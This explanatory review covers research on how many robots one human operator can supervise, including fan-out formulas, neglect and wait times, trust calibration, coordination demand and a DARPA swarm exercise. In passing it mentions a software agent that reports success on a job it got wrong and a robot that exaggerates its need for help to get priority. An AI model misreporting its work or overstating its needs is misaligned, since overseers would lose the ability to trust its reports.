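Crandall and Cummings tested team size directly by having twelve people each run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots fetched objects from an unknown maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something on video. When time ran out, the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

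People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not beyond that. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six. That range would shift if a robot were worth much more or less than an object, but the fan-out formula doesn't include their relative value.

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives the average durations from this experiment, including wait time (WT), the time a robot spends below acceptable performance because the operator is busy or has not noticed it. The last two columns of the table follow from these durations.

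| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Fan-out (NT/IT + 1) | Operator's time taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 s | 22.26 s | 8.71 s | 2.22 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.86 s | 36.63 s | 26.88 s | 3.17 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.82 s | 44.67 s | 45.03 s | 3.82 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.74 s | 52.22 s | 67.58 s | 4.32 | 93% |

The people, robots and interface were the same throughout, yet fan-out nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Most of the change comes from neglect time. With two robots, people had time to spare and kept correcting any robot that seemed to be wandering, which shortened neglect time. With eight, they left each robot alone until it arrived. They also sent the robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer.

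An engineer who had tested only pairs of robots would have concluded that two was the limit, although people did better with four. That conclusion would have underestimated the limit, whereas Perkins and colleagues reported overestimates in 2025.

Other methods did no better. Counting active robots gave a fan-out of about four when people had eight robots, but a lower one when they had fewer robots. The method that had predicted the three-robot teams gave three from the data for two, four or eight robots, and five from the data for six. No method consistently gave a fan-out between four and six.

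Crandall and Cummings conclude that a single number is unlikely to describe a team. They would measure how much an interaction helps, how a robot performs when neglected and how well the operator divides attention among robots. The ordinary formula leaves out the operator's division of attention, which got worse as teams grew. With more robots to choose from, people less often picked the one a simulation identified as best.

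### Robots that wait

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, drop this assumption and distinguish three kinds of waiting. A robot waits during an interaction while the operator gets her bearings and decides what to do (WTI). It waits in a queue while she deals with others (WTQ). And it waits when she has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help (WTSA). Their formula is

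FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

WT = Σ(i = 1 to X) WTQᵢ + Σ(j = 1 to Y) WTSAⱼ

where X is the number of queues that build up and Y the number of periods in which a robot goes unnoticed. IT(WTI) is not a multiplication. It means that interaction time already includes the first kind of waiting, so only the other two are added.

For the robot with a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 30, the basic formula gives a fan-out of four. If the robot also waits for 15 seconds in each cycle, the fan-out falls to 90/(30 + 15) + 1, or three.

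To see how long robots wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each person flew a half-hour session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with thirteen. Groups of three used one of four displays:

- **Manual:** a table of times and targets.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
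- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed aircraft accounted for most of the waiting, 63 percent in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds during interactions and 35 seconds in queues. In the busier session, adding the waits to the formula reduced estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the superactive display, but it was still 36 percent, so even extensive automation did not stop people from overlooking aircraft.

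The active display did worse than its designers expected. People became so absorbed in reducing future bottlenecks that they neglected the aircraft's immediate needs. Fixing one conflict in the schedule sometimes created another, which gave them a new suggestion to work on.

These results are fragile, since only three people used each display. Cummings and Mitchell also had to infer lost awareness from inactivity. They recorded it when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, but an operator thinking about the problem would look the same. Because everyone supervised four aircraft, the experiment shows how much waiting changes the estimate but not whether the new estimate is right.

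Putting the wait times from the team-size experiment into the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 1.83 for teams of two, 1.84 for four, 1.73 for six and 1.63 for eight. These figures are much more consistent than the uncorrected ones, and Crandall and Cummings count that consistency in favour of including waits. But the figures are less than half the team size that worked best. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction, but an upper limit should not be lower than what operators achieve.

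The formula's prediction is too low even after allowing for robots that wait. Fan-out counts only robots that the operator keeps effective, while the best-scoring team may include robots that sometimes wait. In the eight-robot teams, each robot spent about half its time waiting, so on average about four were working or getting attention, compared with the predicted 1.63.

A likely explanation is that the formula treats waiting time as a property of each robot, when it depends on the size of the team. Suppose the operator in the running example has eight robots. Each needs 30 seconds of her attention, so each gets a turn every 240 seconds. In that time, a robot spends 30 seconds with her, works alone for 90 and waits for 120. The corrected formula then gives 90/(30 + 120) + 1, or 1.6. Yet she could run four of these robots with no waiting. The 120-second wait means that eight robots are too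 many, but not that two is the right number.

Unlike other waiting, waiting that happens because nobody has noticed a robot needs attention can persist in a small team. The objection is therefore weaker against Cummings and Mitchell's results, where most of the waiting happened because an aircraft went unnoticed, than against the figures from the eight-robot teams.

Queues and lapses of attention also make it unwise to plan for an operator who is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the running example, each robot takes a quarter of the operator's time, so this limit would allow two robots instead of four. But total output may still rise beyond that point. In the team-size experiment, two robots took up 74 percent of the operator's time, yet the number of objects people collected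 kept rising until they had six robots.

### Simulating the operator

If waiting depends on team size, a model has to work out the waits for each size. Crandall and Cummings did this with a discrete-event simulation, a program that moves from one event to the next, such as a robot reaching its goal or the operator finishing with it. The program needs four descriptions, all drawn from recordings of people using the system:

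- how a robot's state changes while the operator attends to it;
- how its state changes while she is away;
- how long she takes to choose the next robot;
- which robot she chooses.

Each run draws at random from these recorded patterns, so bad luck and queues arise as they would in a real session. Crandall and Cummings averaged 10,000 samples for each prediction. The simulation reproduced the general shape of the results for teams of two to eight robots, though it predicted slightly too few objects collected and slightly too many robots lost. It was least accurate when it used data from two robots to predict results for much larger teams, because people treat two robots differently from eight and the two-robot data doesn't capture that difference.

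Predictions were better for changes to the design. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a study with 64 people. A model built from one version of the system predicted reasonably well what would happen with a different interface or more capable vehicles. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar simulation to teams that mix types of vehicle and checks it against an experiment. The simulation in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) also accounts for the operator's mental workload.

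This detail requires recordings of people working with something close to the finished system, whereas the fan-out formula requires only two durations, which a designer can guess before building anything.

### Telling operators where to look

A model that can show which robot most needs attention could also be used to direct the operator to it. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tried this with the same maze task. In an earlier study with 16 people, average scores had been lower with eight robots than with six. Operators could have avoided this by leaving two robots outside, but only three operators did. Most sent in too many robots and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

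The researchers used the simulation to look for a better way to divide attention. They sorted robots into groups, such as those waiting for a goal or ready to pick up an object, and let the order of priority change every minute. This gave about 110 billion possible strategies. The best one they found should have raised the score for eight robots by nearly three points.

Twelve new people then ran eight robots in three ways. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a button and let the computer choose. Scores did not improve as predicted. The average was lowest when the computer chose, although the differences were not statistically significant.

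The main reason was that people took 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction when the computer chose the robot than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they first had to find out what the robot was doing. The simulation had assumed that a new order of priority would not change interaction time. Once the researchers added the extra time, the simulation's predictions matched the results.

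They had already needed another correction because a computer upgrade between the two studies had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, so people found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20. The match shows that the simulation works with the right durations, but nobody knew those until people had used the new system, so it is an explanation after the fact. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should be used to guide operators rather than to dictate what they do.

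Lewis and colleagues found something similar with alarms. In their first experiment, 30 people searched an office building for victims with six simulated robots, which sometimes got stuck. People saw no alarms, all the alarms at once, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so single alarms should have worked as well as the full list. But people with single alarms were slower than people with the full list to turn to a robot that had a victim in view. Their delays totaled 1,548 seconds on average, compared with 1,303 for people who saw all the alarms and 1,559 for people who saw none. They still found as many victims.

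The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, some of which took longer to repair than others. Doing the shortest job first should get the most jobs done, but people whose alarms followed that order averaged 17 repairs, no better than the 17.8 averaged by people who saw the whole list and chose for themselves. People who had to take failures in order of arrival averaged 15.7.

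Lewis and colleagues suggest that switching tasks is harder when someone else chooses the moment and the robot, or that people ignored alarms that conflicted with their own plans. But choosing robots takes attention that could go to the search, and people with single alarms overlooked fewer victims, 11 or 13 on average compared with 15, and found the work less frustrating.

### A ceiling, a comparison or a forecast?

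The formula gives a true upper limit only if it uses the longest neglect time the robot can manage and the shortest plausible interaction time. Neglect times measured with two robots gave a limit of 2.22, yet people did better with four. Olsen and Wood's neglect times measured without a user were too long to predict real use, but they would work well for calculating an upper limit.

The formula is best supported as a way to compare designs. The calculations for three-robot teams ranked the control schemes almost correctly even when the predicted finishing times were wrong, and interaction effort differed with the smaller display. Olsen and Wood claim only this use for their measure. The task, team size and operators' motivation must be the same for each design, and fan-out should be well above 1. Even then, a design that changes how people work, such as letting the computer choose the next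 robot, can change the durations used in the calculation.

The formula does not reliably predict how many robots a person will manage. Its predictions can be too high because robots wait or because people step in early, and too low because people with few robots give them more attention than they need. In the team-size experiment, correcting for waits made the predictions more consistent but moved them further from the best team size. People's behaviour with two robots is a poor guide to whether one person can run six, so it is better to watch people run six.

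## Does neglect time belong to the robot or to the person?

Olsen and Goodrich introduced neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. But an operator returns to a robot when she thinks it needs attention, which may be well before or well after it does. The time before she returns therefore depends on her judgement as well as the robot's ability.

Olsen and Goodrich thought that timing a robot in actual use was more accurate than timing it with nobody in charge, but the neglect time measured in use depends on how much the user trusts the robot. They left this effect for others to study.

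Predictions have erred in both directions partly because of how neglect time was measured. Olsen and Wood measured it without a user and got times that were too long, while Crandall and Cummings measured it on people controlling only two robots and got times that were too short.

### Splitting neglect time in two

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins and colleagues replace neglect time with how long the robot can run by itself and how long a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The larger the gap between estimate and ability, the further the operator's actual fan-out falls below that bound. In their study, the new model was more accurate than the two most common older ones, which both overestimated fan-out.

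The table illustrates why the gap matters, using the robot from the earlier examples, which can run for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It applies the ordinary fan-out formula with the operator's return time in place of neglect time. The calculation is not Perkins and colleagues' own, and it assumes that robots keep working while the operator attends to them.

| Operator returns after | Robots she can hold | Robots working on average |
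|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90 s | 4 | 4 |
| 140 s | 5.7 | 4 |

An operator who returns to a robot too early wastes her attention, and if she returns too late the robot stands idle. When she returns after 140 seconds, each robot works for 120 seconds of a 170-second cycle and is idle for the other 50. She can look after more robots than an operator who returns on time, but together they do no more work. If she has only four robots, fewer than three are working on average.

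A better robot doesn't help an operator who underestimates it. If engineers doubled the running time to 180 seconds but she kept coming back after 40 seconds, she could still manage 2.3 robots. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) draws a similar conclusion from three experiments, that how far a team can grow depends not only on the robots' autonomy but also on how well the operator's way of dividing attention fits what they can do.

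An average return time can hide a poor fit. If an operator returns after 40 seconds half the time and after 140 seconds the other half, her average of 90 seconds looks perfect, but her robots work for only 95 of every 120 seconds. Even without queues, a team of four would have about 3.2 robots working at a time on average.

Underestimating a robot's neglect time does less harm when the operator is busy. With four robots visited in strict rotation, she can't get back to any of them in under 90 seconds. This may partly explain why people in Crandall and Cummings's experiment left robots alone for longer as their teams grew. A low estimate still does harm if she breaks the rotation to check on a robot she distrusts, or if she refuses to take more than two robots.

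### Asking people for their estimates

To use the split, researchers need to know what the operator expected. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room designed for this kind of research. The player directs robots that carry keys to locks, and must open the main lock before time runs out. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work independently. After that, the player can't watch the robot continuously and sees only a path projected from the estimate and a timer counting down to the expected finish.

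In the simpler version, robots travel in straight lines, so the true running time is easy to calculate from distance and speed. A later version adds walls, traffic and queues of tasks. If the player interrupts a robot in that version, the researchers add the time it has already run to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. The total is itself an estimate, because traffic might have forced a detour.

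*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new, less predictable test environment, and the new model was again more accurate than two older ones. After correction for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within an upper limit, which the older models do not have.

The escape room's countdown timer alerts players when the time they estimated runs out. Most control rooms have no such timer, and an operator's estimate is only one of the things that decide when she returns. She may come back late because she forgot, or early because she had nothing else to do. She may also be fairly sure that a robot will be fine for 90 seconds but still check it after 40 seconds because an accident would be serious.

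### Trouble that would have passed

A self-driving car that has stopped to let passengers out can look much like one that has broken down. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch videos from three, five, seven or nine automated cars and hand over any that needed help to an imaginary second operator. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to call for an intervention (correlation 0.83). Stops for passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 percent of the unnecessary interventions. One participant said that as time passed without news, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate.

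The border around a car's video normally turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell removed this alert from one event near the end of each trial. People then intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss cars that did. They suggest that the alert had made the car seem aware of its situation, so people felt able to wait. They also attribute the extra interventions to a general urge to act, which they did not measure. Intervening took these participants little effort, since someone else would have done the work.

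Even the robot's half of the split depends on which measure of effectiveness people choose. When a car parks, its effectiveness falls to zero if they measure speed but doesn't fall at all if they measure whether passengers get where they are going, so it isn't obvious when its neglect time ends. Olsen and Goodrich describe the opposite case, a robot that drives quickly into a dead end. An operator who steps in early is right to do so because she can see further ahead than the robot can.

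Some robots that get into trouble can get themselves out. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had people supervise three or six simulated robots following planned paths. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray. Six seconds later, unless someone had redirected it, it either returned to its path or stopped completely. Of the 21 people whose data the researchers analysed, 17 said they tried to correct straying robots themselves instead of waiting.

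Bahodi and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust, but the scoring also rewarded quick action. A robot earned ten points a second on its path, five while straying and none once it had stopped. Waiting therefore reduced the score even when the robot recovered, and three participants said they stepped in to get as many points as possible. An operator may fully understand a robot's abilities and still have good reason not to use all of them.

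### Robots that call for help

If a robot reliably signals when it needs attention, the operator no longer has to estimate how long it can work unattended. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, people intervened 92 percent of the time when a car sent a request for help and held back 94 percent of the time when it didn't. These messages influenced people more than the length of the stop did. The operator still has to trust the robot to detect its own problems.

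Robots that call for help save their operator attention, but false alarms use up some of what is saved. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, added the demands of false alarms to the fan-out calculation for humanoid soccer robots. Predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every experiment, whether people steered the robots directly or the robots were partly autonomous. In *Experimenting Extended Neglect Tolerance Model for Human Robot Interactions in Service Missions* (2010), the same group found that including false alarms gave better estimates of performance and attention demand for a service robot used as a walking assistant.

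In the running example, suppose the robot raises one false alarm in each 120-second cycle, and the operator needs 10 seconds to check it while the robot carries on working. The robot then takes 40 seconds of her time per cycle instead of 30, and fan-out drops from four to three, even though the robot can still run for 90 seconds by itself.

Alerts also change where people look. In Bahodi and colleagues' study, participants with six robots reacted to a straying robot about two seconds sooner when a list beside the map showed warnings. But more than half said that when warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. Relying on warnings this way works well as long as every failure produces one.

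### Failures nobody notices

Suppose a drone flies its route perfectly and reports no fault, but its camera has iced over. Its useful running time ended when the ice formed, but the operator has seen no reason to revise her estimate of it. A count of active robots would still include the drone. The escape-room simulation has the same weakness because it treats any activity as acceptable performance. A software agent that reports success on a job it got wrong presents much the same problem.

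The operator can't know when a silent failure will happen, but she can decide how long one may go unnoticed. If a robot usually runs for an hour and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 121. But if no failure may go unnoticed for more than two minutes, she has to look at every robot every two minutes. If each look takes ten seconds, she can supervise at most 12 robots, even if nothing goes wrong.

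This limit comes from the consequences of failure, which are a property of neither the robot nor the operator's estimate. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, discuss vehicles that can drive a whole route by themselves but might hurt someone if they malfunction. A supervisor may check such a vehicle at intervals or keep a little attention on an overview map throughout. She can do neither while the vehicle is in a tunnel without radio contact, though it drives just as well there. Nickerson and Skiena suggest spacing the vehicles so that one is always outside the tunnel and can relay messages to the others. Rescue robots searching rubble are less likely to injure anyone and may be expendable, so the operator can ignore those that get stuck.

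Long periods without trouble may also leave people unprepared. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers' trust in a reliable system rose slightly over the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, when they were already speeding, and two hit an obstacle. These late reactions show that a person in the driving seat, with only one vehicle to watch, can be slow to notice a failure, though they don't prove that trust was the cause.

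### Trust after a single failure

One visible failure can change an operator's estimate of a robot even when the robot hasn't changed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust in a robot during two construction tasks. In the first, delivering materials, the trust score was 65.3 before people had worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after it succeeded, fell to 57.0 after it failed, and recovered to 65.6 when it apologised with a sad face. In the second, the score was 74.2 after a success, 54.1 after a failure and 61.0 after the robot tried to repair trust.

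Such a drop in trust may be justified. Someone who has seen a robot succeed once and fail once has reason to trust it less than someone who has seen only the success. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that measuring calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. A falling trust score alone doesn't show whether calibration has improved or worsened.

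According to earlier work cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), trust falls most after the first failure and less after later ones. Failures of the same kind may also be easier to get used to than varied ones. Professional dancers who worked with an unpredictable robot gradually came to trust it as they learned to anticipate its actions. Under Perkins and colleagues' distinction, the dancers' estimates could improve without any change in the robot.

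*How Can I Trust You?* sets out the hypothesis that drivers monitor an automated car more closely as soon as it fails, and relax only slowly once it works again. If robot operators do the same, one fault in the morning could shorten neglect times all afternoon, even if it never recurs. In the running example, fan-out falls from four robots to two if the operator starts returning after 40 seconds instead of 90.

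Trust scores can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows how many seconds of neglect a drop of 20 points corresponds to. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers very rarely measure trust from behaviour as it happens, and mostly reconstruct it from what people report afterwards. The escape room allows a player's estimate to be compared with the robot's true running time, which gives the error in seconds. Return times by themselves would be a poor substitute, because people sometimes leave robots alone without trusting them. Some of Bahodi and colleagues' participants let robots find their own way back only because they couldn't stop the robots in time.

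## What happens when robots depend on one another or are commanded as a group?

In the examples so far, each robot did its own job and the operator attended to one at a time, so each new robot added roughly the same amount of work. Two common situations break this pattern. When robots have to work together, the operator must coordinate them as well as keep each one going, so she can run fewer. But she can direct many more than the fan-out formula suggests if a single order can set twenty robots moving.

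### Two robots pushing one box

Suppose two robots are pushing a large box down a corridor, one at each corner. If one stops, the other swings the box into the wall. How long an operator can leave one robot alone depends on the other, so a neglect time measured on a single robot is of little use.

Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, extended the neglect-time model to cover such cases. They divide a robot's neglect time into time when the operator is free and occupied time (OT), which she spends controlling other robots so that their actions fit with the first one's. Coordination demand (CD) is the occupied share:

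CD = OT / NT

It is 0 for independent robots and 1 if the operator never has a free moment. Adding the robot's own interaction time to the top and bottom gives team attention demand (TAD), the share of her whole time that the joint task takes:

TAD = (IT + OT) / (IT + NT)

The robot from the earlier examples has a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. If coordinating it with a partner takes 45 of the 90 seconds, coordination demand is 45/90, or 0.5, and team attention demand is 75/120, or 0.63.

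The name is slightly misleading, because occupied time includes attention that the partner would have needed anyway. Two independent robots of this kind would need 60 seconds of the operator's attention out of every 120. The cooperating pair needs 75, so cooperation adds 15 seconds rather than 45.

The same group, at the University of Pittsburgh, tested the measure on 14 people who had never controlled a robot. The participants used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway, and worked on a matching puzzle whenever they had time to spare. When they steered both robots by hand, nobody did any of the puzzle, so coordination demand was 1. This was almost inevitable because the box stopped as soon as they stopped steering.

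With waypoints, both robots could move at once and people had some free time, but less when one robot was a weaker, three-wheeled model than when the two were identical. Unequal pushes kept knocking the box off course. The difference was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.034 for coordination demand and 0.045 for team attention demand).

Software can coordinate robots in place of the operator. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how close together robots had to be to do a joint task, and in one condition software coordinated the robots within small subteams. This automation reduced coordination demand and improved performance.

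Searching a building requires much looser cooperation, since robots mainly have to avoid covering the same ground. In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, Wang and Lewis had 14 people look for victims in a simulated damaged building with three robots. In one condition, the robots divided the search among themselves and people stepped in when they wanted to. These teams found more victims and covered more ground than teams under purely manual control or robots working without an operator.

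However, Wang and Lewis cite a study of simulated firefighting in which human intervention made a cooperating team do worse, apparently because the plans were too intertwined for the operator to follow. This is a serious problem for the neglect-time model, which assumes that an operator's attention always improves performance. The formula can't account for an operator who lowers the team's performance by redirecting one robot and leaving three others waiting for it.

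### How effort grows with the number of robots

Whether an operator can manage a large team depends on how quickly the work grows as robots are added. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a classification by Lewis, Wang and Scerri, based on how computer scientists measure the growth of a program's running time with the size of its input. The table illustrates three classes with invented durations. An order takes 30 seconds, whether it goes to one robot or to all of them, and coordinating robots that depend on one another takes another 10 seconds per pair.

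| How effort grows | Example | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | "Everyone return to base" | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Proportional | Sending each robot to a different room | 60 s | 120 s | 240 s | 480 s |
| Faster than proportional | Arranging robots that must all fit together | 70 s | 180 s | 520 s | 1,680 s |

The bottom row grows so fast because the effort depends on the number of pairs, and 16 robots form 120 pairs. Graicunas's relationships between subordinates multiply in the same way. Cooperation takes less effort when each robot has to match only its neighbours, as when robots carry a long pipe in single file. Each new robot then adds only one pair, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots.

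The span of control shrinks even if each pair of robots needs only a little of the operator's time. If each robot in the running example needs a 30-second visit every 120 seconds, the operator can manage four independent robots. If each pair also needs 10 seconds in that period, three robots fill her time, with 90 seconds for the robots and 30 for the three pairs.

The classes describe commands, and the same robots can receive all three kinds in one afternoon. An operator might send out a whole fleet with one order, guide several rovers to separate doorways, and then bring three of them together around one target. As the fleet grows, she spends more and more of her time on the commands whose effort grows fastest, even if she seldom gives them.

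*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) suggests giving the three kinds of command to different people, called the commander, operator and coordinator. It also reports that, for the proportional kind, people who gave waypoints to individual robots in simulated search and rescue were at or over their limit with 12 robots.

### Robots that compete for the operator

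Robots with separate jobs can still interfere with each other by competing for the operator's time. Goodrich and colleagues constructed an example in which two robots must cross a room quickly by one of three corridors. The quickest is so narrow that the operator has to steer a robot through it by hand, which takes all her attention. The middle corridor needs only occasional waypoints, so she can guide both robots through it. The widest takes longest, but a robot can drive through it without her help.

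Suppose each robot chooses for itself. Goodrich and colleagues turned the problem into a grid puzzle, in which gates close on one robot when the other takes the best route, and counted the steps each robot needs to reach its goal:

| | Robot B shares | Robot B demands full attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A shares** | A 11, B 11 | A 19, B 7 |
| **Robot A demands full attention** | A 7, B 19 | A 16, B 16 |

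Whatever B does, A gets there sooner by demanding full attention. It takes 7 steps instead of 11 if B holds back, and 16 instead of 19 if B demands full attention too. The same is true for B, so both demand it and take 16 steps when they could have taken 11. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all held back.

The operator could choose for the robots, but this would give her another task and leave the robots unattended for longer. A central program could also choose, but Goodrich and colleagues preferred robots that learn to share without one, so that the team can keep working if any single part fails.

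The dilemma also disappears if engineers program each robot to minimise the two robots' total steps. Sharing is then better whatever the other robot does, because the total is 22 steps instead of 26, or 26 instead of 32. No robot in the researchers' experiment faced such a choice, so the example shows how competition could arise but not how often it does. Competition seems most likely where different suppliers' robots share an operator and each supplier has tuned its own robot to finish fast. A robot that exaggerates its need for help would go to the front of the queue.

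### One order for many robots

Strategy games such as *StarCraft* let a player select fifty soldiers and send them all to attack with a click. Robot designers have borrowed this idea and the sports playbook, from which a captain calls a prepared play and the players work out their own movements. Wang and Lewis summarise studies with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people who called plays won more often and finished faster than people who gave each robot waypoints. Letting people switch between the two methods improved performance further, but they reported a higher workload.

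When an operator commands robots in groups, fan-out measures how many groups she can handle. The operator in the running example can attend to four things in rotation. If each is a group of ten robots that carry out an order together, she directs 40 robots with the same effort, but the formula still gives a fan-out of four.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an extreme case of group command. Players of an online game used the arrow keys to steer up to 500 simulated robots, and every robot received the same push in the same direction. The robots had no autonomy, so the player could never look away, and fan-out was one, counting the whole swarm as one unit.

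Players used the swarm to push a large hexagonal block through an S-shaped maze. Times were shortest with about 130 robots, although the researchers had expected larger swarms to be faster. An order took the same number of key presses at every swarm size, and the swarm's total force was also the same. Becker and colleagues suggest that the best number depended on the relative sizes of the robots, the block and the obstacles. For a swarm like this, the geometry of the task may limit the useful number of robots long before the operator's attention does.

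Another version of the game varied what players could see. They finished fastest when the display showed only the swarm's average position and an ellipse for its spread, and more slowly when it showed every robot. Test players found it overwhelming to follow 100 robots. But the researchers recorded times only for completed games, so the results exclude players who gave up.

Problems with individual robots limit group command, and a swarm's average position doesn't help the operator find the one robot that has fallen into a ditch. Suppose each robot needs 30 seconds of individual attention once an hour. Ten robots take up five minutes of the operator's hour, and 120 take up all of it. A single order may be enough to direct the whole swarm, however large, but the effort of dealing with exceptions still grows in proportion to the number of robots.

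### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-documented attempt to command a large swarm outdoors comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Two teams developed swarms of small, cheap drones and ground rovers for use in towns, and tested them in mock towns at army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that a single human can.

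The swarm commander worked indoors, out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started each stage with a signal and could add new tactics from a menu. Software then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras or equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Drones flew home by themselves when they finished.

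In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to American football. The commander picks a play and makes small adjustments, "like a quarterback would in the NFL".

To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks turned these signals into separate estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The researchers added a figure for visual workload and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

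Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores were in the overload range. This is 3.1 percent, or about half an hour in total. The peaks came in clusters:

| Period | Scores in overload | Longest unbroken overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 3.1% | 4 min 15 s |
| 16 November, whole shift | 7.7% | 3 min 35 s |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 16.2% | 2 min 10 s |
| 17 November, midday shift, with high winds and network failures | 6.1% | 4 min 15 s |

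On 16 November, the team wanted to impress visitors by getting every vehicle moving at once. The vehicles blocked one another's paths above and around the launch area. They could usually sort this out themselves, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early and wrote new tactics to get them moving. The highest score of the exercise, 70, came a few minutes later, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those coming home had finished their jobs or been "neutralised" by simulated enemies.

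The next day, the mobile network kept failing, and the longest overload came while the commander was trying to issue orders to a malfunctioning system. Later in the shift, one type of drone began falling, probably because of the wind, and colleagues were pressing the commander to bring the rest back before the display had recovered.

Starting a prepared plan took little work, though one commander found it nerve-racking. Both commanders said that picking out individual vehicles was hard. On one occasion, the automatic selection couldn't reliably separate simulated drones from real ones, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Another time, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said. These peaks in workload fit the growth classes well, since the work became heavy when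 commanders had to direct vehicles individually instead of as groups.

The 3.1 percent is a rough estimate, and the true share of time in overload could be higher or lower. Vision was probably the commander's busiest sense, but an eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used a constant average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and random values replaced most of its readings. Stress also raised heart rate and breathing, which inflated the physical part of the score. On 16 November, the commander reported very high stress but only moderate workload.

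### What counts as supervising a hundred robots

In the shifts that the researchers measured, a single commander had at most about 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above the hundred in the title. Not all of them were moving at once. On 16 November, 91 real vehicles were ready and 74 of them set out during the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and simulated enemies disabled many vehicles soon after launch.

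The team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area for its last shift, but two commanders shared them, each taking half the town. One said this made the work easier, while the other said it was harder because they had to warn each other about their plans and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. The researchers had workload data only for the commander who found it easier.

The commander also had help from other people, who laid out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the software that passed on orders. Someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones, and a team leader told the commander what to do next. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

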